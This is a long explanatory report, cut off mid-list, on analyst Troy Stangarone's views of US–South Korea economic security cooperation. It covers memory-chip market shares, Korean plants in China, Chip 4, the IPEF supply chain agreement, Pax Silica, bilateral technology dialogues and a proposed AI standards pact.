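# Troy Stangarone on US–Korea economic security cooperation and chip supply chains

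## Who Stangarone is and why South Korea matters to the chip supply chain

Troy Stangarone is an American analyst of Korean trade and technology policy. His subjects include how the United States, South Korea and other allies should secure their supply of semiconductors, the chips that artificial intelligence runs on. Governments now treat this as a matter of economic security, which means protecting a country's economy from disruption or coercion through its trade, technology and supply chains. Discussions of economic security usually also involve supply chain resilience, the ability of a production network to keep delivering, or recover quickly, when a supplier, route or country fails.

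In *The Role of South Korea in the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain Strategy*, a three-page brief written in April 2023 for the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US research institute, Stangarone (2023) argued that Washington cannot carry out its chip policy alone. It needs allied governments to enforce its export controls (rules requiring a government licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or users) and foreign firms to build factories in the United States. South Korea matters for both. The argument depends on facts about who makes which chips and where, some of which have changed a lot since 2023.

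### Career and the Korea Economic Institute

Stangarone once worked for Senator Robert Torricelli on foreign affairs and trade. When he wrote the brief, he was Senior Director at the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), a Washington think tank, where his duties included relations with Congress. He then moved to the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, where he directed the Korea centre. His KEI biography now lists him as a Visiting Senior Fellow there and a non-resident fellow at the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. He also writes a column for The Korea Times and contributes to The Diplomat.

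KEI's president, Snyder, writes in *Message from the President* that the institute is "fully funded" by the South Korean government through the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), a public research institute. KEI has therefore registered as KIEP's agent under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that requires people who do political or public-relations work in the United States for a foreign principal to register, label their material and disclose their money and activities. KEI's *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which covers the six months to February 2026, reports receipts of $1,361,925 and spending of the same amount on KIEP's behalf. It also reports that KEI engaged in political activity, which the law defines broadly as anything meant to influence American officials or the American public on policy.

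The two institutes agree on KEI's annual work plan together, according to the contract terms filed by the Korea Economic Institute (2025), which suggests that the funder has a say in what KEI works on. KEI also exists to support the partnership between the two countries, so it is unlikely to publish much arguing that the partnership's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

This does not mean that Seoul dictates what a KEI author writes, or that the writing is false. According to Snyder, an independent board oversees KEI, KEI takes no position on specific policies, and its staff and guests express their own views. This is KEI's description of itself, and the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the department does not endorse a filing's accuracy by accepting it. But the department also describes FARA as a disclosure rule, meant to let the public and lawmakers know where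 information comes from, not to discourage the activity itself.

KEI did not publish the 2023 brief, and the author's note gives Stangarone's KEI title without the registration. Foreign Policy's *Troy Stangarone*, an older author page, did print the registration beside his name. The brief also closes with a list of steps Congress could take, several of which would help Korean firms. None of this makes its figures wrong, and most of them are easy to check against other sources. The affiliation is more likely to show in the emphasis. Stangarone describes the worries of Seoul, Samsung and SK Hynix in some detail but gives only a couple of sentences to the American reasons for restricting China.

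### How a chip is made, and who makes it

No country makes advanced chips entirely by itself. The work starts with design, in which engineers use specialised software to lay out the circuit. American companies lead at this stage. Nvidia, AMD and Apple are fabless, meaning they design chips but leave the manufacturing to others.

A chip factory, or fab, then needs machines and very pure chemicals. Stangarone says Europe and Japan play the crucial roles in supplying both. He leaves out the United States, which is odd in a brief about American export controls. US licensing rules can apply to a Korean factory in China largely because of American toolmakers.

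Fabrication plants, or fabs, build circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. Taiwan is far ahead in logic chips, which do the computing. The Taiwanese company TSMC accounts for over 90% of contract production at the leading "nodes", the newest generations of manufacturing, according to *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), a study of the Korean chip industry by AMRO, the regional body that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea. South Korea leads in memory chips, which hold data. A modern fab costs $15–25 billion, so a customer who loses one supplier cannot expect another to appear quickly.

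The last step is packaging, which involves cutting the disc into separate chips, sealing them and wiring them so they can connect to other components. Much Korean memory goes to China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia for assembly and integration into other products. Taiwan leads in the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory.

Contract manufacturing, also called the foundry business, means making chips to another company's design. TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer and Samsung the second largest. Stangarone put South Korea's share of the foundry market at 18%.

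### Why AI needs Korean memory

The two main kinds of memory chip are DRAM and NAND. DRAM holds the data a computer is using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND is slower but keeps its data without power, so storage drives use it.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another, connected vertically and placed right beside the processor. The short distance and the many parallel connections let it transfer far more data per second than ordinary memory modules. This matters for AI because a model is a very large collection of numbers, and the processor has to read many of them to produce each piece of an answer. Getting the numbers to the processor often takes longer than the arithmetic, which leaves an expensive processor idle. AI data centres also need ordinary DRAM in their servers and NAND in their drives, so the Korean firms sell them all three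 kinds of memory.

Stangarone wrote his brief in April 2023 and understandably didn't mention HBM or AI, which are now the strongest reason for his conclusion. He relied instead on three figures: Samsung and SK Hynix had nearly 70% of the world DRAM market and about 50% of NAND, and South Korea had 37% of the world's capacity for making chips smaller than ten nanometres.

The first two have held up reasonably well. *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026) gives the research firm TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026, when Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue and SK Hynix 28.7%, or 66.5% together. The American firm Micron took 20.6%. AMRO puts the two Korean firms higher, at roughly three-quarters of DRAM supply. For NAND in the same quarter, *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026) cites the research firm Counterpoint, which put Samsung at 28% of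 revenue and SK Hynix at 19%, or 47% together.

Chinese competitors, which the brief does not mention, have meanwhile grown. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reported that CXMT's share of DRAM revenue reached 9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. YMTC had 13% of NAND revenue and, by Counterpoint's count, 16% of shipments measured by storage capacity.

The 37% figure is the weakest of the three. Stangarone took it from the consultancy McKinsey and added that the rest of this capacity was in Taiwan. This makes South Korea look like a solid second source for the most advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with TSMC's share of over 90% at the leading nodes. Part of the difference is that the first figure measures capacity below a fixed size, while the second measures actual contract production at whatever size counts as leading. Still, customers who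 need the newest logic chips mostly buy them from TSMC, so 37% probably overstates the share of that business Samsung could take over in an emergency.

South Korea's position is now strongest in HBM. The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) gives Counterpoint's revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total is 101% because of rounding). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, but 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, notes that Bernstein based the estimate on regional export statistics.

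It matters little for the security of supply which Korean firm is ahead, but Micron's share matters more because Micron is the only large alternative. In September 2025 Emily Benson, a former adviser at the US Commerce Department, put the two Korean firms' combined share at about 95% in the Korea Economic Institute's *Memory Serves* (2025). If her figure is comparable with Counterpoint's, which is not certain, American buyers have a little more choice than they did. They would still struggle to build AI data centres at anything near the present rate without Korean memory.

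South Korea in turn depends on chips. They made up 18.9% of the country's exports in 2022, according to Stangarone, and 24.4% in 2025, according to AMRO. In November 2026 their share was 51.8%, or $62.98 billion of $121.64 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Chip exports in that month equaled more than a third of those for all of 2025.

The November figure calls for caution because most of the jump comes from higher prices. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, found that NAND revenue rose by around 400% year on year while shipments, measured by storage capacity, rose only 14%. AMRO notes that memory prices fell 40–60% in past downturns, and another such drop would quickly reduce chips' share of exports. Even at the lower 2025 figure, about a quarter of South Korea's export income depends on a single industry,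 which partly explains why Seoul negotiates so carefully over American chip rules.

### The plants in China

South Korean companies make a good part of this memory in China. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. The table shows each plant's share of its company's total DRAM or NAND output.

| Plant | Firm and product | Stangarone, 2023 | AMRO, 2026 |
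|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung, NAND | 40% | about 30–40% |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix, DRAM | half | about 35–40% |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, NAND | 30% or more | about 35–37% |

The newer numbers are estimates from industry reports, so small differences mean little. The drop at Wuxi is large enough that it may be real. It would fit a company that puts its new investment elsewhere, though a change in how analysts made the estimate could also explain it.

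On either set of figures, each firm makes roughly a third or more of its output of these products in China, whose chip industry the United States is trying to hold back. The plants use American tools, so US export controls and the conditions on American chip subsidies directly affect them. Neither firm could easily leave, because replacement fabs are expensive. China is also the main customer for South Korea's chips, and together with Hong Kong it has received around 60% of the country's chip exports over the past decade.

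### Two shocks

South Korean officials had reason to worry about supply chains before Washington tightened its chip controls in 2022. In July 2019, during a dispute over Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour, Japan imposed controls on exports of fluorinated polyimide, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride to South Korea. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that lets a fab print a circuit, and hydrogen fluoride is used for etching and cleaning. Fabs need only small quantities of both, but cannot run without them.

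Japan and South Korea are both American allies, so the Japanese restrictions suggest that buying from allies is not enough to make a supply chain safe. Stangarone draws a different lesson. He points out that the American company DuPont invested in photoresist production after the restrictions, and he complains that Washington has otherwise paid little attention to how US investment in South Korea could help the supply chain the two countries share.

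The second shock came in November 2021, when China halted exports of urea, a cheap chemical that modern diesel vehicles need to clean their exhaust. South Korea turned out to have many similar dependencies. In *How South Korea Is Trying to Increase Its Supply-Chain Resilience*, an article for KEI, Jones (2026) cites trade figures showing that in the first nine months of 2021, 3,941 of South Korea's 12,586 imported products came at least 80% from a single country. China was that country for 1,850 of them, the United States for 503 and Japan for 438.

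Seoul has since tried to reduce the risk. In December 2023 it identified 185 imported materials and parts and set a target of cutting average dependence on particular countries from 70% in 2022 to 50% or less by 2030. A law in force since June 2024 provides public support for 300 "economic security items" and an early-warning system. Jones approves of the effort but worries about its cost, and thinks production should be brought back to South Korea only as a last resort.

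Progress on the original problem looks modest, since AMRO still considers South Korea highly dependent on imports of the three materials that Japan restricted in 2019. In 2026 a new supply problem arose with helium, which cools chips during production. Samsung and SK Hynix were buying 65% of their imported helium from Qatar, which stopped producing it shortly after war broke out in the Middle East.

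## Agreements among several countries: Chip 4 and the IPEF supply chain agreement

At an event hosted by the Washington think tank Brookings in May 2022, Stangarone said of supply chains that "you can't do this on a bilateral basis" (Brookings 2022). He wanted governments to choose partners based on where chips actually come from, instead of working with "pre-set boxes".

Stangarone was agreeing with fellow speaker Miyeon Oh of the Atlantic Council, who had just sketched a group of this kind. The United States and South Korea would lead it, alongside Japan and Taiwan, and it could include the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Members would warn one another of supply risks, share stockpiles, map their supply chains and monitor government measures, including export controls, that might interfere with them. Stangarone spent only a few sentences on the idea before moving on to vaccines and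 green finance, so he was expressing a general preference more than a plan.

Washington has tried three such groupings since 2022. The first, Chip 4, was the closest to Oh's sketch.

### What Washington proposed in 2022

President Biden proposed Chip 4 in March 2022, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The “Chip 4 Alliance” and Taiwan–South Korea Relations* (2023), though some reports date the idea to 2021. It would bring together the United States, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to make the supply of semiconductors more secure. The US government called it the East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Network, as the Korean newspaper Asia Economy explained in July 2022, but almost everyone else called it Chip 4 or Fab 4.

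On paper, the four Chip 4 members complement one another. The United States supplies design and tools, Japan chemicals and machines, Taiwan logic chips, and South Korea memory. According to Foreign Brief's *South Korea to Issue Semiconductor Alliance Decision*, the United States argued that the four could produce chips more efficiently together.

It was much less clear what the members would do. Delegates to a preliminary meeting would work out how far each member would take part, so Seoul had to decide whether to attend before it could know what it might be joining. Nearly two years later, American and Korean experts were still asking Washington for concrete objectives, in a discussion summarised by Pacific Forum (2024), a foreign policy institute in Hawaii.

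### Why Seoul hesitated

By July 2022 Japan and Taiwan had agreed to join Chip 4, according to officials cited by The Korea Times (2022). South Korea had not, and a senior official in its presidential office told Asia Economy that the government had no settled position.

The main reason was China, which buys most of South Korea's chip exports and hosts large Samsung and SK Hynix plants. Park reported in *Will South Korea join US-led chip alliance ‘Chip 4’* that Beijing regarded the proposal as a plot to shut China out of chip production. South Koreans also remembered 2017, when China punished their tourism and retail companies after Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system.

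Taiwan's membership created a further risk for South Korea. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory and objects when other governments treat it as a state, so it might object to South Korean officials meeting Taiwanese ones. The group's bland official name, which omits the word "alliance", may have been an attempt to reduce that risk.

Some Korean politicians thought staying out of Chip 4 was riskier than joining. Yang Hyang-ja, who chaired a special committee on the chip industry, urged President Yoon to join. She pointed out that Samsung's market value had risen from 339 to 377 trillion won in two years, while TSMC's had risen from 348 to 518 trillion (Moon, *Yang Hyang-ja urges Yoon to join 'CHIP4 Alliance'*). This is weak evidence for joining, since the two companies sell different products and memory prices swing a lot. Even Yang said that South Korea could not ignore the Chinese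 market.

In August Seoul told Washington that it would attend the preliminary meeting, with conditions, Lu reports in *South Korea enters 'Chips 4' preliminary meetings, but not without conditions*. According to the Watching America commentary *What the Chip 4 Controversy Has Left Us*, China's first response was milder than many had feared. When the Korean foreign minister told his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, of the decision on 9 August, Wang answered with a general appeal for stable supply chains and a "win-win situation". The commentary adds that hardly anyone in the United States was discussing Chip 4, and that one official at an American chip company had first heard of it from South Koreans.

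In mid-September, Jeong's *Concerns Over China's Retaliation and International Conflicts Hinder US-Led CHIPS Act* cited a Financial Times report that the meeting still had not happened. According to the report, the delay was due to fear of Chinese retaliation and bad relations between South Korea and Japan, and Seoul was the most hesitant of the four.

### Whether Chip 4 was ever formed

Writers still disagree on South Korea's status in Fab 4. In April 2023, Stangarone called the country a "participant". In March 2024, Lee (2024) still called the alliance "proposed" in the Fortune article *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply*. Six months later, Hu (2024) wrote in *Cross-Strait Tensions* that South Korea had "recently joined".

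Official statements support Stangarone's wording, but only weakly. South Korea's foreign ministry confirmed that the four governments held a preliminary video meeting in late September 2022, and Taiwan's government announced in February 2023 that senior officials had held a first full meeting, also by video. That month, the French think tank Ifri (2023) listed Chip 4 among the American initiatives that the Yoon government had come forward to support.

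South Korea took part in Chip 4, but the group seems to have no founding document or secretariat, so there was little to join in the way a country joins a treaty. Hu's "recently" is hard to match to any event in 2024. Chip 4 now looks dormant, and the Trump administration has focused on a different grouping.

Stangarone gave Fab 4 a single sentence in his 2023 brief. He wrote that Seoul was raising its complaints about American chip rules through a bilateral channel, the US–Korea Supply Chain and Commercial Dialogue (SCCD), and in meetings with US officials. This is slightly at odds with what he said in 2022. Securing supply may well require many countries, but South Korea took its requests directly to Washington.

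### Export controls and the cartel charge

Critics suspected that Chip 4 was meant to get allies to enforce American export controls. One speaker at the Pacific Forum discussion guessed that its only purpose would be controls, particularly on China's access to advanced technology and skilled engineers. Others expected it to favour American companies.

John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' lobby, had already denied on a visit to Seoul that the group was about China (Lee, 2022, *US chipmaking association chief stresses Chip 4 Alliance not about China*). His denial is weak evidence of the group's purpose, because he did not speak for the US government and the association's members sell to China and would rather not provoke it.

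The order of events is a better defence against the claim that Chip 4 was meant to implement US chip controls. Washington imposed its sweeping controls in October 2022, months before senior officials from the four had their first full meeting.

The Fortune article raised a different worry, that the four would become a chip cartel like OPEC, the oil exporters' group, with companies taking political direction. The worry has some basis, because the four governments between them host nearly every important supplier and could do a lot of damage by acting together. But OPEC works by setting production quotas, and nothing in the public record of Chip 4 suggests quotas or price targets. The members' companies also compete fiercely for customers, Samsung with TSMC and Micron with SK Hynix. And all four governments have been paying for more chip factories, while a cartel would normally limit supply.

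### How the IPEF agreement works

The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF), a US-led arrangement of 14 countries launched in May 2022, covers far more than chips. Its four subjects are trade, supply chains, clean energy, and tax and corruption. Its members include South Korea, Japan, India, Australia and seven Southeast Asian countries, but not China or Taiwan.

The IPEF members announced on 27 May 2023 that they had substantially concluded negotiations on a supply chain agreement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Statement on the Substantial Conclusion of IPEF Supply Chain Agreement Negotiations*. They signed it behind closed doors in San Francisco on 14 November, according to officials cited in Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S., IPEF partners sign supply chain agreement*. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that it took effect on 24 February 2024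 for the first five countries to ratify. South Korea was the sixth, and the agreement took effect there on 17 April 2024, according to Asia Economy's *IPEF Supply Chain Agreement to Take Effect Domestically on the 17th*. Stangarone's brief, published a month before the talks concluded, does not mention IPEF.

The *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Agreement Relating to Supply Chain Resilience*, available from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), requires each party to give the others, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect for it, a list of the sectors or goods it considers critical. A sector or good is critical if a shortage would threaten national security, public health and safety, or the wider economy. Each government judges this for itself, considering factors such as dependence on a single supplier, and can change its list at any time.

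A Supply Chain Council, with one senior official from each country, meets about once a year and works from these lists. When at least three countries have named the same sector, the Council can set up a team to write an Action Plan for it within a year. The plan might recommend finding new suppliers, financing a project jointly or clearing a bottleneck at a port. The agreement does not oblige governments to join a team or carry out the recommendations. The Council's first workplan, which DFAT dates to September 2024, provided for four teams, including one on semiconductors.

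The Crisis Response Network also has one senior official from each country. It serves as an emergency channel when supplies fail, and it can simulate shortages to prepare. South Korea became its first chair in July 2024 and hosted an exercise on minerals in October 2025. A third body handles labour rights.

The agreement uses binding language ("shall") mostly for procedure. Parties must appoint their officials, submit their lists, report on progress each year and protect one another's confidential information. The wording is softer on the things that would matter most in a shortage. Each party "is committed to" minimising unnecessary trade restrictions and to helping others "to the extent possible". It only "intends" to monitor its own import dependence, and the parties only "intend" to avoid making a shortage worse. Any party may also take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect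 its essential security interests.

No party can give notice of withdrawal from the IPEF supply chain agreement until 24 February 2027, and withdrawal normally takes effect six months after notice. The United States therefore remains a party until at least late August 2027, even if the Trump administration opposes this Biden-era agreement. Because the duties are so light, it could also stay in and do very little.

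### A sudden halt in photoresist

If a fire at a Japanese plant cut off South Korea's supply of photoresist, Seoul could decide for itself that this counted as a disruption and ask for an emergency meeting of the Network, which should take place within 15 days. It would then have to tell the other members the cause of the disruption, its possible length, the sectors it would affect, the government's response and the help Seoul wants. It could leave out proprietary information, which may well include how much photoresist Samsung has in stock.

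Tokyo can then let Korean firms know when the plant is likely to reopen. Washington can put them in touch with American producers and encourage those producers to make more. Customs offices can speed up shipments, and several governments could arrange joint purchases.

This might be very useful to a small country with few contacts in the industry. But Samsung presumably knows every serious photoresist maker already. It can't switch quickly, because a fab has to test a new photoresist before using it in production, which can take months. No one at the meeting can order a company to sell to South Korea or make a government open its stockpile.

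Seoul worries more about a repeat of 2019, when the Japanese government restricted exports. Sim Jinsu, a South Korean trade official, argued in The Star's *South Korea taps US trade deal to prevent chip spats with Japan* (2024) that unilateral Japanese controls would now violate the agreement, and that all 14 members would review such changes together.

This claims too much, because the DFAT text commits Japan to minimising "unnecessary" restrictions but gives the other members no power to approve or reject a control. Japan described its 2019 controls as a security measure, and the agreement lets each party judge its own security needs. South Korea could request consultations, and Japan would have to reply promptly in writing. If the reply took ten days and settled nothing, the talks could start as late as day 70. The agreement provides no tribunal or penalty if the talks fail.

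The supply chain agreement would help even less against the other shocks South Korea has had. China, which stopped urea exports in 2021, and Qatar, whose helium shipments stopped in 2026, are not parties to it. The Network could have helped South Korea look for other suppliers in both cases, but the Chinese and Qatari governments would not have been in the meetings.

### No market access and no enforcement

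Lee Hye-min, a veteran Korean trade negotiator, anticipated much of this. Speaking at the Brookings event two days after IPEF's launch, he said it included too few offers from the United States. Trade agreements usually lower tariffs for their members, but IPEF would not, so he wondered how it could favor goods from friendly countries. He also warned that without independent arbitration, governments might change their rules slowly or not at all. Another speaker, June Park, doubted that a supply chain arrangement without Taiwan could help much with chips.

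Korea Pro, a news and analysis site, was harsher, suggesting in the same month that Seoul liked the "toothlessness" because its economic planners would not have to commit to anything.

Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, replied to Lee at the event. She relayed the administration's argument that the average American tariff was already below 2.5%, which left little to cut, but admitted that this ignored high tariffs on particular goods. Vietnam had once agreed to stricter labour standards because it wanted to sell more clothes and shoes to Americans. Her better argument was that even a simple early-warning system makes a country safer.

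That seems right about sharing warnings. Governments don't need a tribunal to make them do it, because each wants to receive the others' warnings. But when a government has decided to block exports, the final text supports Lee's view. CSIS's *Assessing IPEF's New Supply Chains Agreement* called the agreement a positive step but questioned how binding it would be.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel initially signed its founding declaration, which had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The two counts agree if Taiwan is not a signatory. That would fit NE Global's *U.S. launches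 “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, which reports that Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest.

Pax Silica covers much more of the supply chain than Chip 4 did. Its members want to cooperate on minerals, energy, manufacturing and AI infrastructure as well as chips, and to invest in production in countries they trust. Its American sponsors are also more open about the rivalry behind it. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, speaking at the Hudson Institute, presented it as part of winning the AI race and making American-led systems the global default. The declaration avoids naming China, but Digital Watch's *Nations unite to strengthen AI and chip networks* noted that many readers took its references to overcapacity and dumping as veiled criticism of Beijing.

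South Korea took weeks in 2022 to agree to one preliminary Chip 4 meeting, but it was among the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration. Signing was probably easier because many countries took part and Taiwan attended only as a guest. Seoul has stayed involved since, and Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina went to the second summit in Washington in June 2026 to discuss AI and chip supply chains, according to IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

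In November 2026 ten governments, including South Korea's, went further and signed a San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes it as an effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Critics feared Chip 4 would have a similar purpose. The declaration seems to have little force so far, since Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it provides for five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions.

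Bean lists the usual complaints about Pax Silica: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best-placed grouping for the job. Stangarone made his remarks on Fab 4 and "pre-set boxes" more than two years before Pax Silica existed, but its membership comes closer to what he and Oh had in mind, despite the obvious absence of Taiwan. The United Kingdom was in from the start. The European Union, home to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, signed in June 2026.

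Qatar, South Korea's main helium supplier, signed the San Francisco Declaration. This puts the two countries in the same group, which neither Chip 4 nor IPEF did. However, no declaration would have kept Qatar's helium plants running through a war.

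## US–Korea technology dialogues and the proposed AI standards pact

South Korea's direct channel to Washington on chip rules was at first a series of dialogues that began in 2021.

### The channels

The Semiconductor Partnership Dialogue came first, in December 2021. Officials below the rank of minister from the South Korean trade ministry and the US Commerce Department discussed supply chains, research, workers and investment. A few months earlier, during the global chip shortage, Commerce had asked chipmakers for data on their stocks, orders and customers. The request was formally voluntary, but Samsung and SK Hynix worried about trade secrets and withheld some details. The dialogue at least gave Seoul a regular meeting where it could raise such concerns, though it produced little that was visible outside the two ministries.

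In May 2022 Presidents Biden and Yoon agreed to raise the talks to ministerial level, which created the SCCD. The US commerce secretary and South Korea's industry minister lead it, and it covers export controls and the digital economy as well as chips. It first met in Washington on 27 April 2023, during Yoon's state visit, and met again in June 2024. Apart from producing joint statements, it was probably most useful for putting the American officials who write export rules in contact with officials from South Korea, whose companies must follow those rules.

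The two presidents also announced a Next Generation Critical and Emerging Technologies Dialogue during the state visit, run by their national security staffs. It met in Seoul in December 2023 and covered chips, batteries, biotechnology, quantum technology, telecoms and AI. The meeting produced mostly a list of areas for joint work.

It is unclear whether any of these three dialogues still meets in 2026. The Trump administration has dealt with Seoul mainly through negotiations over tariffs and investment, and through Pax Silica.

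On 29 October 2025, during Trump's visit to South Korea, the White House science adviser and the Korean science minister signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. The two governments intend to promote exports of American and Korean AI together, including hardware, models, applications and standards, and to cooperate more closely on protecting sensitive technology. On standards, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and South Korea's AI Safety Institute are to work on ways to measure and test AI systems.

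The bargain makes economic sense. CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* describes the United States as leading in AI models but having lost parts of its manufacturing base, and South Korea as strong in chips and factories. But the memorandum is not binding. Washington signed a similar one with Britain in September 2025 and paused it three months later over unrelated trade complaints.

### What Seoul got over the CHIPS Act

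In the 2023 brief, Stangarone wrote that dialogue through the SCCD and other channels "has helped South Korea ensure that its concerns are considered". The claim is modest, because a government can consider a complaint and then reject it. He made it the same month the SCCD held its first ministerial meeting, so his evidence must have come mostly from lower-level talks and the other channels.

The US Commerce Department published its terms for chip subsidy applicants in February 2023. According to Stangarone, Seoul objected that companies had to hand over information about their management, profit projections and technology, share some of their profits, and accept ten years of limits on expanding in China.

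The first two were connected. A company receiving more than $150 million had to forecast the cash flow from its new plant. If the plant then did much better than forecast, the company would pay the government part of the excess, up to 75% of the subsidy. This scheme required detailed forecasts, which for a chip plant reveal what the company expects to charge and what share of its chips will work. Samsung would very much like to keep that information from its competitors.

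South Korea's trade minister took the complaints to Washington in March. Later that month Commerce published its draft limits on expansion in China, which were milder than Korean companies had feared. Stangarone agrees that they eased the worry about China but says that "broader issues persist". At the SCCD meeting in April, the ministers promised to keep consulting to reduce uncertainty and burdens for investors, but did not promise to change any particular term.

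Seoul asked again in May, in written comments on the draft China limits. The final version in September relaxed some details but kept the main cap on expansion. Commerce also kept the profit-sharing requirement. When the US government took a stake in Intel in August 2025, it agreed to cancel the profit-sharing terms in Intel's subsidy, so Commerce had evidently been writing them into contracts. Samsung and SK Hynix both signed subsidy agreements in December 2024. They may have privately won concessions on disclosure, but Commerce never dropped the general requirement.

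Seoul got a hearing and some small changes, which is roughly what Stangarone claimed but much less than Seoul had asked for. Even these changes are hard to credit to the dialogue, because anyone could comment on the draft, and American and Taiwanese chipmakers had their own reasons to want looser terms.

### Does Washington act alone anyway?

A sceptic would say that the talks produce friendly statements and Washington then does as it likes, and there is plenty of evidence for this. In May 2022, while Biden was in Seoul, Hyundai announced that it would build electric cars in Georgia. Three months later, Congress limited a tax credit of up to $7,500 to electric cars assembled in North America, which made Hyundai's imports ineligible years before the Georgia plant could replace them. In October 2022, Washington restricted exports of chip technology to China.

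The counterargument is that South Korea usually got a concession afterwards. The US Treasury let leased cars qualify for a tax credit wherever they were assembled, a change Seoul had lobbied for. Samsung and SK Hynix got a one-year waiver for their Chinese plants within days of the chip controls, then a standing authorisation (VEU status) in 2023. When Washington decided in August 2025 to withdraw that authorisation, it gave the companies four months' notice. The waiver and the notice were valuable to companies with billions of dollars of equipment in Xi'an or Wuxi.

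The AI company Anthropic was giving selected organisations early access to its model Mythos so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before hackers found them. On 2 June 2026 it added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to the programme, including Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, Herald Business reported. About ten days later, a US export control measure took the Koreans by surprise.

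The government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic turned them off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell who was foreign. It announced the suspension on 12 June, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The models stayed off for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

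The emergency order also hit American customers, so it would be unfair to call it a snub to Seoul, but it came less than eight months after the two governments had agreed to cooperate on AI exports. Dialogue seems to work best on rules that move slowly through a draft, a comment period and a final version, and it is much less useful when the White House decides something in a week.

### Stangarone's proposal

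In 2026 Stangarone published "Japan, South Korea, and Europe Need an AI Standards Pact with the United States" in The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine. The Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, where he is a non-resident fellow, lists the article among its recent work. His thesis, as given in the title, is that the allies need the pact. This fits his preference in 2022 for choosing partners according to the problem.

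The title does not specify what the pact would contain, and "AI standards" can mean different things. A technical standard is a written specification, agreed by experts, of how to make, measure or test something. A law might require an AI system to be "accurate" and "robust", while a standard would specify which tests engineers should run and what records they should keep. Standards are voluntary by themselves, but companies have a strong reason to follow one once a regulator accepts compliance with it as evidence of compliance with the law. This is why GMF's *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy*, a collection on cooperation between the United States, Japan and Europe, treats standards as a means of determining who gets into a market. Its editors worry that China is gaining influence in the international bodies that write them.

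Suppose a Korean start-up sells software that ranks job applicants. South Korea and the EU both treat hiring as a sensitive use of AI, and both want the company to manage risks, keep records and put a human in charge. If their regulators want different tests, the company has to test twice and keep two sets of documents. If each round cost $200,000, a figure invented for this example, three markets with different tests would cost the company $600,000. Samsung could easily afford that, but a start-up with $2 million in sales might give up on two of the markets.

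When their rules differ, governments can adopt the same standard, or they can keep their own rules and accept one another's test results, which is called mutual recognition. Under an agreement from the late 1990s, American laboratories can test telecoms equipment against European requirements, and European laboratories can test it against American ones. Mutual recognition is politically easier than adopting a common standard because no parliament has to give up its law.

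But mutual recognition of testing has little value unless both sides require tests. If only one does, it gives up some control over who does the testing and gets very little in return. This is an awkward problem for any AI pact between these four parties, because their rules differ so much.

### Four kinds of AI rules

South Korea has the most complete set of AI rules in force. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the second comprehensive national or regional AI law after the EU's. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as an attempt to reduce social harms while helping the industry grow. Harms that preceded the law included abusive language from a chatbot, which its makers suspended in 2021, and the use of AI in 2024 to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls.

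The Act puts duties on companies according to what their AI does:

- Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and label its output.
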